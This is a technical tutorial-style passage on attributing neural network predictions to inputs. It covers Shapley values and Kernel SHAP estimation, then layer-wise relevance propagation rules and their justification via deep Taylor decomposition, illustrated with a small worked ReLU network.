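# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Learning-to-Explain Methods for Attributing Neural Network Predictions

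## What does it mean to attribute an output to inputs?

Feature attribution is the task of dividing a single prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, an attribution shows how much the applicant's income and debts each changed the score. When a network finds a tumour in a scan, an attribution marks the pixels that led to that finding. The best-known methods are based on the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to split a team's earnings among its members. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, and learning to explain (L2X), from 2018, produce attributions in other ways.

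### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation to the sum. A whole layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the biases, and σ is the activation. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Attribution begins after training, with the weights fixed, and deals with one output at a time, such as the score for "dog" in a network that scores a thousand kinds of object.

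Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to show most of the difficulties. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input x = (2, 1), with all biases zero. The first hidden neuron comes to 3 and the second to 1, so the output is 2. How much of that 2 is due to x₁, and how much to x₂?

The gradient is an obvious candidate for an attribution, but it describes the function only near the current input. It lists how fast the output changes when each input moves a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. Computing it takes little compute, since a single backward pass through a network yields all the slopes. Near (2, 1) both hidden neurons are positive, so the ReLUs have no effect and f simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The gradient is therefore (0, 2), which suggests that x₁ does not matter. Yet setting x₁ to zero cuts the output from 2 to 1, because the function is flat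 in x₁ only down to x₁ = 1 and slopes below that. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) make the same objection to gradient × input, a popular refinement that multiplies each slope by the value of its input. They argue that the slope of a strongly nonlinear function is only local information and does not show what an input contributed overall.

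### Scores and subsets

An attribution usually assigns each input a signed number, positive if the input pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Most methods also aim for these numbers to add up to a specified total. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes this total as f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the prediction and the output at some reference input x′. The numbers describe only the model's behavior, so a large score for a symptom means that the symptom moved the model's diagnosis, but is not evidence that treating the symptom would help the patient.

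The other form is a subset of the inputs. For a 400-word film review, a method can pick out the ten words that matter most instead of scoring every word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brings 26 explanation methods, which include both forms, into one framework. It describes a selection as a coarse attribution in which each input scores either one or zero.

An attribution can take the form of scores or a subset of the inputs. Scores divide a total among the inputs, while a subset contains inputs that are supposed to produce nearly the same prediction without the rest. Neither form can replace the other, because a subset doesn't show whether its members raised or lowered the output, and ranking inputs by score doesn't determine which ones would suffice. For example, if two words in a review carry the same message, both may score well even though either would be enough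 alone.

### What it takes to remove an input

Nearly every method of measuring an input's contribution compares the prediction with what it would have been without that input. This is difficult because a trained network takes a fixed number of inputs, so some other value has to replace the one removed.

The simplest solution is a baseline, a fixed value that stands in for an absent input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for vision models and an embedding vector of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). A fixed baseline needs only one run of the network per comparison, but the attributions depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. In the small network above, the zero baseline leaves a difference of 2 to share out. With (0, 1) as the baseline, the output starts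 at 1, so the difference is only 1, and all of it belongs to x₁ because x₂ never changes. With (1, 1), the output starts at 2 and there is nothing to divide. Sarpong and Commey, who work through a similar case, regard each such answer as correct for its own baseline, since each baseline sets up a different comparison. Users of a heatmap are seldom aware that it depends on a comparison at all. A black baseline, for instance, gives no credit to black pixels, even if the picture shows a black cat.

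A second possibility is to fill the gap with values drawn at random from other examples and average the outputs over many draws, so that the result doesn't depend on a single reference point. The third is to draw only values that plausibly go with the inputs still in place. If a medical record says that the patient is pregnant, a random draw for the missing "sex" entry will be male about half the time, while a conditional draw will almost never be. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used SHAP framework, define an absent input in the conditional way. To make the computation practical, they allow inputs to be treated as independent of one another, which makes the conditional draw the same as the random one. This shortcut is understandable because, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*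 (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated for every combination of inputs.

Baselines and plain random draws produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so training did not push the network to respond sensibly to them. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and filling in the rest from other digits produces a speckled patchwork that nobody would write. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels images full of random black pixels "dog". An explanation of a real dog photograph would then depend partly on how the classifier responds to black pixels, which the photograph does not contain.

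Frye and colleagues also measured how often explanations went wrong, using artificial data where the right answer was known. Each example had 20 inputs, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1, except in the one per cent of examples that were outliers, where the first five inputs followed the opposite value. A detector learned to spot the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation had to give those five inputs the five highest scores. With random draws, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because the splicing turned ordinary examples into artificial outliers. Conditional draws did far better, but they were sampled from the true distribution, which is not available for real data.

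### The Shapley value

Any of these removal rules defines a table with one row for each subset S of the inputs. The row gives the value v(S), the output when only the inputs in S are present. For the small network with a zero baseline, the table has four rows.

| Inputs present | Input to the network | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (2, 0) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| x₂ only | (0, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
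| both | (2, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The quickest way to get scores from such a table is occlusion, which removes one input at a time from the full set and records the drop in output. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, and removing x₂ lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 3, although the output to be explained is only 2, because occlusion counts twice the part of the output that depends on both inputs being present.

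Shapley's solution is to add the inputs one after another, credit each with the change it makes on arrival, and average over all possible orders. If x₁ comes first it adds 0, and if it comes second it adds 2 − 1 = 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For x₂ the two figures are 1 and 2, and the average is 1.5. The scores now sum to 2. For d inputs, collected in a set N, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

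where the sum runs over every subset S of N that does not contain input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The bracket is the change that i makes on joining S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

The usual argument for this way of averaging over others is that it alone satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the full difference between the prediction and the starting point. *Symmetry* requires two inputs that have the same effect in every combination to receive the same score. The *dummy* axiom gives a score of zero to an input that never changes the prediction. *Linearity* requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

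The proof that only one formula satisfies these four axioms is short. Any table of values is a weighted sum of simple tables, each of which is 1 when every input in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. In each simple table, inputs outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and inputs inside it get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, the attributions for the original table are the same weighted sum of these shares. In the example, x₂ alone contributes 1, x₁ alone contributes 0, and having both adds a further 1. Splitting that further 1 evenly gives 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, as before.

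The axioms support one method less strongly than they appear to, because they are statements about the table v, which depends on the rule for removal as well as on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found so many variants in use, with such different results, that they wrote of "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". In their sharpest example, which uses conditional draws, a model takes two inputs, x and y, and computes y². The case being explained has x = 5 and y = 5, values that occur nowhere else in the data. Knowing either input is enough to identify the case, so the two split the credit equally, about 11 points each, even though the model's formula does not contain x. The scores therefore satisfy the dummy axiom for the table but not for the model. The same thing happened with a linear model of diabetes progression, where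 seven of the ten inputs played no part but still received scores.

Frye and colleagues take the opposite view. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same predictions on 98.5 per cent of the data. Yet under random draws, the retrained network's average score for sex was zero, presumably because inputs correlated with sex now carried the same information. An auditor relying on that score would have approved a model that treated men and women much as before.

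The two camps disagree about what it means for a model to use an input. Sundararajan and Najmi require the input to appear in the computation, while Frye and colleagues require only that the information in the input bear on the result. Someone who wants to know what a particular network computes has good reason to prefer the first definition, but someone checking for discrimination has good reason to worry about it. The axioms don't rule out either definition, because both kinds of Shapley value satisfy them for their own tables.

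### What the exact answer costs

The table has four rows for two inputs and 2^d rows for d inputs, and each row takes at least one run of the network. Twenty inputs require about a million runs, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at 20 to 25 inputs. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and therefore 2^784 subsets, a number with 237 digits. Faster exact algorithms exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but for neural networks in general the values have to be estimated.

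The standard estimator is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper. It replaces the average over orders with a regression. It samples masks that keep some inputs and hide the rest, runs the model on each masked input, and fits each output as a constant plus one number for every input kept. The fit gives the most weight to masks that keep very few inputs or nearly all of them. It must also match the outputs for the empty and full sets exactly, which ensures efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that, over all possible masks and with the right weights, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In the small network, the two one-input masks have equal weight and outputs of 0 and 1, and the fitted numbers must sum to 2. The closest fit raises both outputs by a half, giving the Shapley values 0.5 and 1.5.

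Using only a sample of the masks gives an estimate, so we need to know how large the sample must be. *Adalina* (2026) proves that, for an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, on the order of d log d / ε² runs are enough for an error of ε. This grows much more slowly with d than 2^d, the number of possible masks, but cutting the error to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared current estimators at a budget of roughly 100 runs per input, or 1,440 runs for a language model with 14 inputs and 11,126 for a data set with 101.

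Better sampling has somewhat reduced the number of runs needed. A common method is to follow every sampled subset with its complement, the inputs that the subset left out. Part of the table is the same for a subset and its complement, and this part doesn't affect the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues explained that pairing works because it cancels this part out. *ShapleyOG*, published by Rundel, Witter and colleagues in November 2026, also chooses each new pair based on the results so far. Over 14 test problems, its method had the lowest average error at every number of runs tested, from 256 to 8,192. At best, it needed about half as many runs as its strongest rival.

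Even half of several thousand runs is a lot for explaining one prediction. At a tenth of a second per run, 4,096 sequential runs take almost seven minutes, and each new example needs its own set of runs. The image problems in that benchmark have only 14 or 16 inputs each, so each input is a patch of the image rather than a pixel.

LRP passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, without removing any inputs. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it until the whole score is distributed over the inputs. L2X does most of its computation in advance by training a second network on many examples. For each new example, this network learns to select a small set of inputs that carries as much information as possible about the model's output.

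## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a set of constraints and not as one algorithm. Any way of sending the output score back through a network counts as LRP if it meets them. The relevance of the output neuron has to be the score f(x) itself. Each neuron then splits its relevance into portions, which Bach and colleagues call messages, and sends one to every neuron that feeds it. If Rᵢ←ⱼ stands for the message from neuron j to neuron i in the layer below, then

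Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ  and  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

A neuron sends out exactly as much relevance as it holds (first equation), and it holds the sum of the messages that arrive from the layer above (second equation). The messages between two adjacent layers therefore add up to the total relevance of each layer, so the two totals are equal. This is true for every pair of adjacent layers down to the inputs, so the relevance in every layer adds up to f(x). This property is called conservation. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since whatever flows into a neuron also flows out of it.

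Relevance can be positive or negative, marking evidence for or against what the classifier is detecting. Bach and colleagues had in mind classifiers whose score is above zero if the picture contains, say, a cat, and below zero if it does not, so a score of zero is the most uncertain.

Conservation alone barely constrains how relevance is distributed. In the example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons have values 3 and 1, and the output is their difference, 2. Suppose we split that 2 in proportion to 3 and 1, ignoring the minus sign. The hidden neurons receive 1.5 and 0.5, which add up correctly, but the second neuron gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues give this counterexample for linear classifiers in general. Under such a split, every input's relevance has the same sign as f(x), so a picture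 classified as a cat would contain no evidence against a cat. They prefer to give each input its own term of the sum plus an equal share of the bias, which here gives the hidden neurons 3 and −1.

They also suggest a constraint that the larger of two positive contributions to a neuron should not receive the smaller message. Their formulas satisfy it, but they left it out of the definition, and it would not rule out the split into 1.5 and 0.5 anyway. The propagation rule, which is the formula for the individual messages, therefore determines the attribution.

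### The basic rule

Let zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ be the sum that neuron j computes before its activation function, where aᵢ is the output of neuron i in the layer below. The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to the sum. If f(x) were a single such sum without a bias, these products would already divide it up. The basic rule extends the idea to neurons whose relevance differs from their sum, by giving neuron i the same fraction of the relevance as it contributed to the sum:

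Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Later papers call this LRP-0 or the z-rule. A neuron gets no relevance if it is inactive or if its connections to the layer above have zero weight.

The example takes two steps. At the output, the contributions are 3 and −1 and the sum is 2, so the hidden neurons receive 3/2 × 2 = 3 and −1/2 × 2 = −1. The first hidden neuron got 2 of its 3 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, and passes its relevance on in those amounts. The second got 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which makes a sum of 1. Its relevance of −1 becomes 2/1 × (−1) = −2 for x₁ and −1/1 × (−1) = 1 for x₂. The totals are

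R₁ = 2 − 2 = 0  and  R₂ = 1 + 1 = 2.

The second neuron lowers the output, and x₂ lowers that neuron's activation, so the message from the neuron to x₂ is positive. A message has the opposite sign to the relevance of the neuron sending it whenever the input's contribution has the opposite sign to the sum it belongs to.

Bach and colleagues point out that once we know a neuron's relevance, the way to divide it does not depend on the activation function, which turns the neuron's summed input into its output. LRP can therefore handle functions with jumps or corners, where gradients do not exist. Layers that only rearrange or combine values also need little extra treatment. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend that when a max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, all its relevance should go to that largest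 input. An average-pooling unit is a linear neuron with equal weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, can be folded into the weights of the neighbouring layer before LRP starts.

Biases are less easy to deal with, because a bias contributes to the sum but isn't an input that anyone wants to see in the explanation. Take a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), at the same input (2, 1). Its output is 2. The basic rule gives the inputs 2 and 1, for a total of 3. In general, Bach and colleagues show, the neurons below receive

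Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

in place of Rⱼ. A positive bias absorbs some relevance when the sum is positive, and a negative one injects some, here half as much again. Conservation still holds if we treat the bias as an extra neuron whose output is always 1, since its relevance of −1 brings the total back to 2. Another solution is to leave the bias out of the denominator. The inputs then receive 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2 without help. Both conventions are common, and which one a program follows affects more than the total.

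### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

Multiplying the example network's gradient, (0, 2), by the inputs gives the same scores, 0 and 2. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved that the basic rule gives exactly gradient × input in any ReLU network, provided that the biases stay in the denominators.

The proof works downward from the output. Let gᵢ = ∂f/∂aᵢ be the slope of the output with respect to the activation of neuron i. The claim is that Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ for every neuron. It holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for a layer, so that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, and consider the layer below. If neuron j is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged and aⱼ = zⱼ. The message to neuron i is then

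(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × zⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

because zⱼ cancels. If neuron j is inactive, its activation and hence its relevance are zero, and it sends nothing. Neuron i therefore receives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active neurons above it. By the chain rule that sum is gᵢ, since an active ReLU has slope 1 and an inactive one has slope 0. So the claim holds for the lower layer too, and by the same step for every layer down to the inputs.

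The cancellation needs aⱼ = zⱼ, so the denominator has to include the bias. When it does, the inputs to the single neuron above get scores of 2 and 1, the same as gradient × input. Without the bias, the scores are 4/3 and 2/3, which don't match.

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from derivative-based methods and more general. This is true of its constraints, but in the most common kind of network, their simplest rule gives the same result as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues' objection to gradient × input therefore also applies to this rule, which gives x₁ no credit here.

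For other activation functions, the two methods give different results. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the rule still follows the chain rule, but replaces each activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and ratio are equal. For the S-shaped function tanh at an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.33, so relevance still passes through where the gradient has nearly vanished.

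The equivalence also means that the basic rule for a ReLU network can be computed from an ordinary gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that gradient × input contains no fractions, so no denominator can come too close to zero.

### What happens when a sum is close to zero

Bach and colleagues saw it as a drawback of their basic rule that the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ has no upper limit as zⱼ approaches zero. If x₂ in the example increases from 1 to 1.99, the second hidden neuron's sum becomes 0.01, made up of 2 from x₁ and −1.99 from x₂, so the two fractions are 200 and −199. The neuron's relevance also shrinks, to −0.01, so the messages stay finite at −2 and 1.99, but they are still far larger in magnitude than the neuron's effect on the output, which is only 0.01. If x₂ rises to 2.01, the neuron switches off and both messages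 vanish. The score of x₁ then jumps from 0 to 2, while the output barely changes, from 3.98 to 4.01.

The table shows the scores of x₁ and x₂ under four rules for the hidden layer. The output layer uses the basic rule in every case.

| Rule for the hidden layer | Input (2, 1), output 2 | Input (2, 1.99), output 3.98 | Input (2, 2.01), output 4.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 and 2 | 0 and 3.98 | 2 and 2.01 |
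| ε = 0.1 | 0.12 and 1.88 | 1.77 and 2.12 | 1.95 and 1.96 |
| γ = 1 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 1.98 and 2.00 | 2 and 2.01 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.99 and 1.99 | 2 and 2.01 |

The ε rule, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites this as ordinary backpropagation with a softened ReLU. The ε rule multiplies by zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) for each active neuron, provided zⱼ includes the bias, whereas the gradient multiplies by 1. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with a sum of 3.99 keeps 98 per cent of its influence on the scores and one with a sum of 0.01 keeps 9 per cent, which is why the jump in the table nearly disappears.

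Adding ε means that some relevance is lost between layers. For a positive sum, the neurons below receive Rⱼ × (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε)), so ε absorbs relevance much as a positive bias does. At (2, 1.99), the two scores add up to 3.89 instead of 3.98. A very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance. The constant can serve different purposes depending on its size. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) sets it to 10⁻¹⁶, in a variant that counts only positive contributions, purely to avoid dividing by zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 in every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from chaos theory. That is large enough to smooth the scores, though they still resemble gradient × input.

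Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that stabilises the messages without this leak. It divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ,  with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ denote its positive and negative parts. Each denominator is the sum of the parts with one sign, including the bias if it has that sign. Positive and negative terms therefore can't cancel inside a denominator, so it doesn't matter if their combined sum is near zero.

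Many later papers write the same rule with a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1. Samek, Montavon and colleagues used this form in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) and recommended α = 2 and β = 1 (β = −1 in the original notation), which they found to produce sharp heatmaps for many networks. The two conventions also allow different rules. Bach and colleagues gave α = β = 1/2 as an example, which gives credit to inputs that inhibit the neuron they feed. *EVO-LRP* (2025), which uses the minus sign, excludes such cases by requiring β ≥ 0. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) still uses the original constraint, α + β = 1, so readers have to check the sign before copying parameters.

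*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* reports that the rule became quite unstable for β other than zero when many inputs or weights were zero. The example network shows one way this can happen. Its first hidden neuron has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. If a program replaces that fraction with zero and uses α = 2, the neuron has a relevance of 3 but passes on 6.

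Setting α = 1 and β = 0 avoids this problem because only inputs with positive contributions receive relevance. For non-negative activations, this is called the z⁺ rule. In the example, the first hidden neuron again sends 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, but the second sends its entire −1 to x₁, the only input that contributed positively to it. Both inputs therefore score 1, and the explanation no longer shows that x₂ contributed negatively to the second neuron.

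The γ rule is a compromise. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before working out the fractions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

The index k runs over the neurons that feed neuron j, and the rule treats any bias like a weight. For γ = 1, the second hidden neuron's contributions of 2 and −1 become 4 and −1, which sum to 3. Its relevance of −1 is therefore split into −4/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. Adding the 2 and 1 from the first neuron gives totals of 2/3 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂. Without biases, and with non-negative activations, no input's fraction of an active neuron's relevance can exceed 1 + 1/γ, which is 2 for γ = 1.

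Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and as γ grows without limit, the rule approaches the one with α = 1, β = 0. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, report that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, give more robust scores that are also closer to Shapley values in practice. In the example, γ = 1/2 happens to match the Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5 exactly, but the input (3, 1) would need γ = 2/3.

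### Different rules at different depths

The two hidden neurons in the example network produce one jump, but a deep ReLU network has many neurons close to their switching points, so its gradient can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. Researchers call this the shattered-gradient problem, and it makes heatmaps from the basic rule look like noise. The z⁺ rule removes the noise, but it also removes evidence against a class. If we also use it at the output of the example network, the second hidden neuron receives no relevance and the scores become 4/3 and 2/3, which ranks x₁ above x₂.

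Practitioners therefore combine rules into what they call a composite. The usual composite for image classifiers assigns rules by layer type. The fully connected layers near the output, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, get the basic rule or the ε rule. These rules treat positive and negative contributions alike, which keeps the explanations for different classes distinct. The many convolutional layers below, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, get the αβ rule or the γ rule. These rules favor positive contributions, which assigns relevance to groups of pixels. According to Samek and colleagues, this is more practical than determining the positive or negative effect of each pixel, which is difficult through so many layers.

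The first layer needs its own rule because the αβ and γ rules assume non-negative inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values often are, since many programs shift them to an average of zero. The simplest choice is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. The w² rule divides it in proportion to the squared weights. For pixels, the zᴮ rule uses the lowest and highest possible values, lᵢ and hᵢ, to replace each contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻. The w² and zᴮ rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives propagation rules from a linear approximation at each neuron.

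For several years, researchers judged composites by how their heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure the benefit, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. They used pictures in which people had drawn a box around each object, and computed what share of the positive relevance for an object's class fell inside its box. One test used about 10,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC, many of which show objects of several classes, and a network with 13 layers by the paper's count. The other used the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, each labelled with one class, and VGG-16, which has 21 layers by the same count. Relevance is hardest to place inside the box when the object is small, so the table gives the average shares for objects whose box covers at most a quarter of the picture.

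| Rules | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 31% | 40% |
| Basic rule in every layer | 24% | 24% |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 16% | 31% |
| Relevance spread evenly over the picture | 10% | 13% |

Of the two uniform strategies, the αβ rule does worse than the basic rule on PASCAL VOC but better on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weaker result on PASCAL VOC to its tendency to highlight every object in the picture, whatever the class. ImageNet pictures usually have no second object, and the basic rule suffers more from the deeper network. The composite does best on both datasets. In one picture of a cat next to a dog, the uniform rules produced almost the same heatmap for "tiger cat" as for "Bernese mountain dog", while the composites highlighted the right animal for each class.

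This test measures where the relevance falls, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the score more, and the difference was clearest for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but if the network recognised a particular picture by its background, a heatmap focused on the object would do well on the test despite being wrong.

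The standard composite isn't the best choice for every network, either. In a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects, Samek and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0 in every layer of the image-processing part, because earlier experiments had found that this beat a composite. They also mention a text classifier for which the ε rule worked well. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1, β = 0 in all hidden layers, which leaves no parameter to set, and then trying other combinations if there is an objective measure of quality for the task.

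*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes this need for tuning as the main problem with the modified rules, because users must set γ, ε, α and β, or mix the rules, for each data set. *EVO-LRP* automates the tuning with an evolutionary search, but the resulting heatmaps can be no more faithful than the measure the search optimises. "LRP scores" for the same prediction can come from quite different methods, so they mean little without a list of the rules and parameters used for each layer.

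### One modified backward pass

To run LRP, a program first evaluates the network as usual and stores the activations. It then goes back through the layers and does the same four things in each. For the γ rule, as an example, it

1. computes the sums zⱼ again with the modified weights,
2. divides each neuron's relevance Rⱼ by its sum,
3. sends the quotients backward through the modified weights, just as backpropagation sends slopes, and
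4. multiplies what arrives at each neuron below by that neuron's activation aᵢ.

The third step is the same matrix operation as in an ordinary gradient computation, so existing software can do most of the computation. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP as a modified gradient for this reason. The chain rule multiplies one matrix of derivatives per layer, and LRP replaces these matrices with others. A rule conserves relevance if every column of its matrix sums to 1.

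*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared the speed of LRP with that of two other methods. With VGG-16 on a graphics processor, LRP produced 204 explanations per second. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points between a baseline and the input, produced 5.8 using 25 evaluations per picture. Occlusion, hiding one patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time, produced 2.4. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, the figures were 189, 8.7 and 4.0. One LRP explanation took about three times as long as a forward pass, or roughly as long as computing one gradient. Unlike Kernel SHAP's running time, LRP's grows with the number of inputs only because a network with more inputs takes longer to run.

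LRP needs access to the inside of the network, whereas Occlusion and Kernel SHAP work with any model that returns an output, even one that runs on another company's server. LRP requires the weights, the activations and a suitable rule for every kind of layer, and in the past programmers often had to write these rules separately for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids much of this work by operating on single operations, such as addition or multiplication. Software like PyTorch already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP passes relevance along the same graph.

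Each backward pass explains only one number, and the resulting relevance depends on which number is chosen. A classifier usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities, and LRP normally starts from a class's score before the softmax. These scores can rise for several classes at once. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives the example of a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive. When LRP started from the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles received positive relevance. When it started from the logarithm of the odds for "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive's relevance turned negative, because the locomotive made a rival class more likely.

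LRP's implicit comparison with zero can be inappropriate for networks that predict a quantity. If a network estimates from a photograph that someone is 60 years old, few people want to know what distinguishes the face from a newborn's. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise against applying unmodified LRP to such models and recommend choosing a reference value that suits the question.

A backward pass also produces relevance scores for all the hidden neurons, which methods that only remove inputs do not provide. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses these scores to find out which features a network detected at a given place. In a convolutional layer, all the neurons that apply the same filter form a channel, and many channels respond to something recognisable, such as fur or eyes. Because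 relevance is conserved, adding up the relevance of a channel's neurons gives the channel's contribution to the prediction. Setting the relevance of all other channels to zero and continuing the backward pass to the input produces a heatmap for that channel alone. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the bird's head. The channel scores showed that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, which the separate heatmaps located on the bird's body.

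## Are the propagation rules justified?

Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that spreading f(x) evenly over an image's pixels would conserve relevance, and that assigning all of it to the first pixel would also conserve relevance. They considered the choice among LRP's rules mainly heuristic and proposed a theory from which rules would follow.

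### From root points to rules

The theory starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line (or, with several inputs, a plane) that touches it at a chosen point. Suppose that this point x̃ is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0. Then

f(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) + error

and each term of the sum can serve as the score of one input. For a picture of a building, a good root would be the same picture with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so that x − x̃ contains only the building. Finding such a root for a whole network takes a slow search that can fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time.

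Take a neuron whose relevance equals its output, Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), with a bias that is zero or negative. An inactive neuron has nothing to distribute. For an active one, Montavon and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick a direction v and move the inputs along it, to ãᵢ = aᵢ − t·vᵢ.
2. Find the distance t at which the neuron's sum reaches zero. Each unit of t lowers the sum by Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ, so t = Rⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ.
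3. Multiply each input's change, t·vᵢ, by its slope, which is the weight wᵢⱼ.

The message to neuron i is therefore

Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ × Rⱼ

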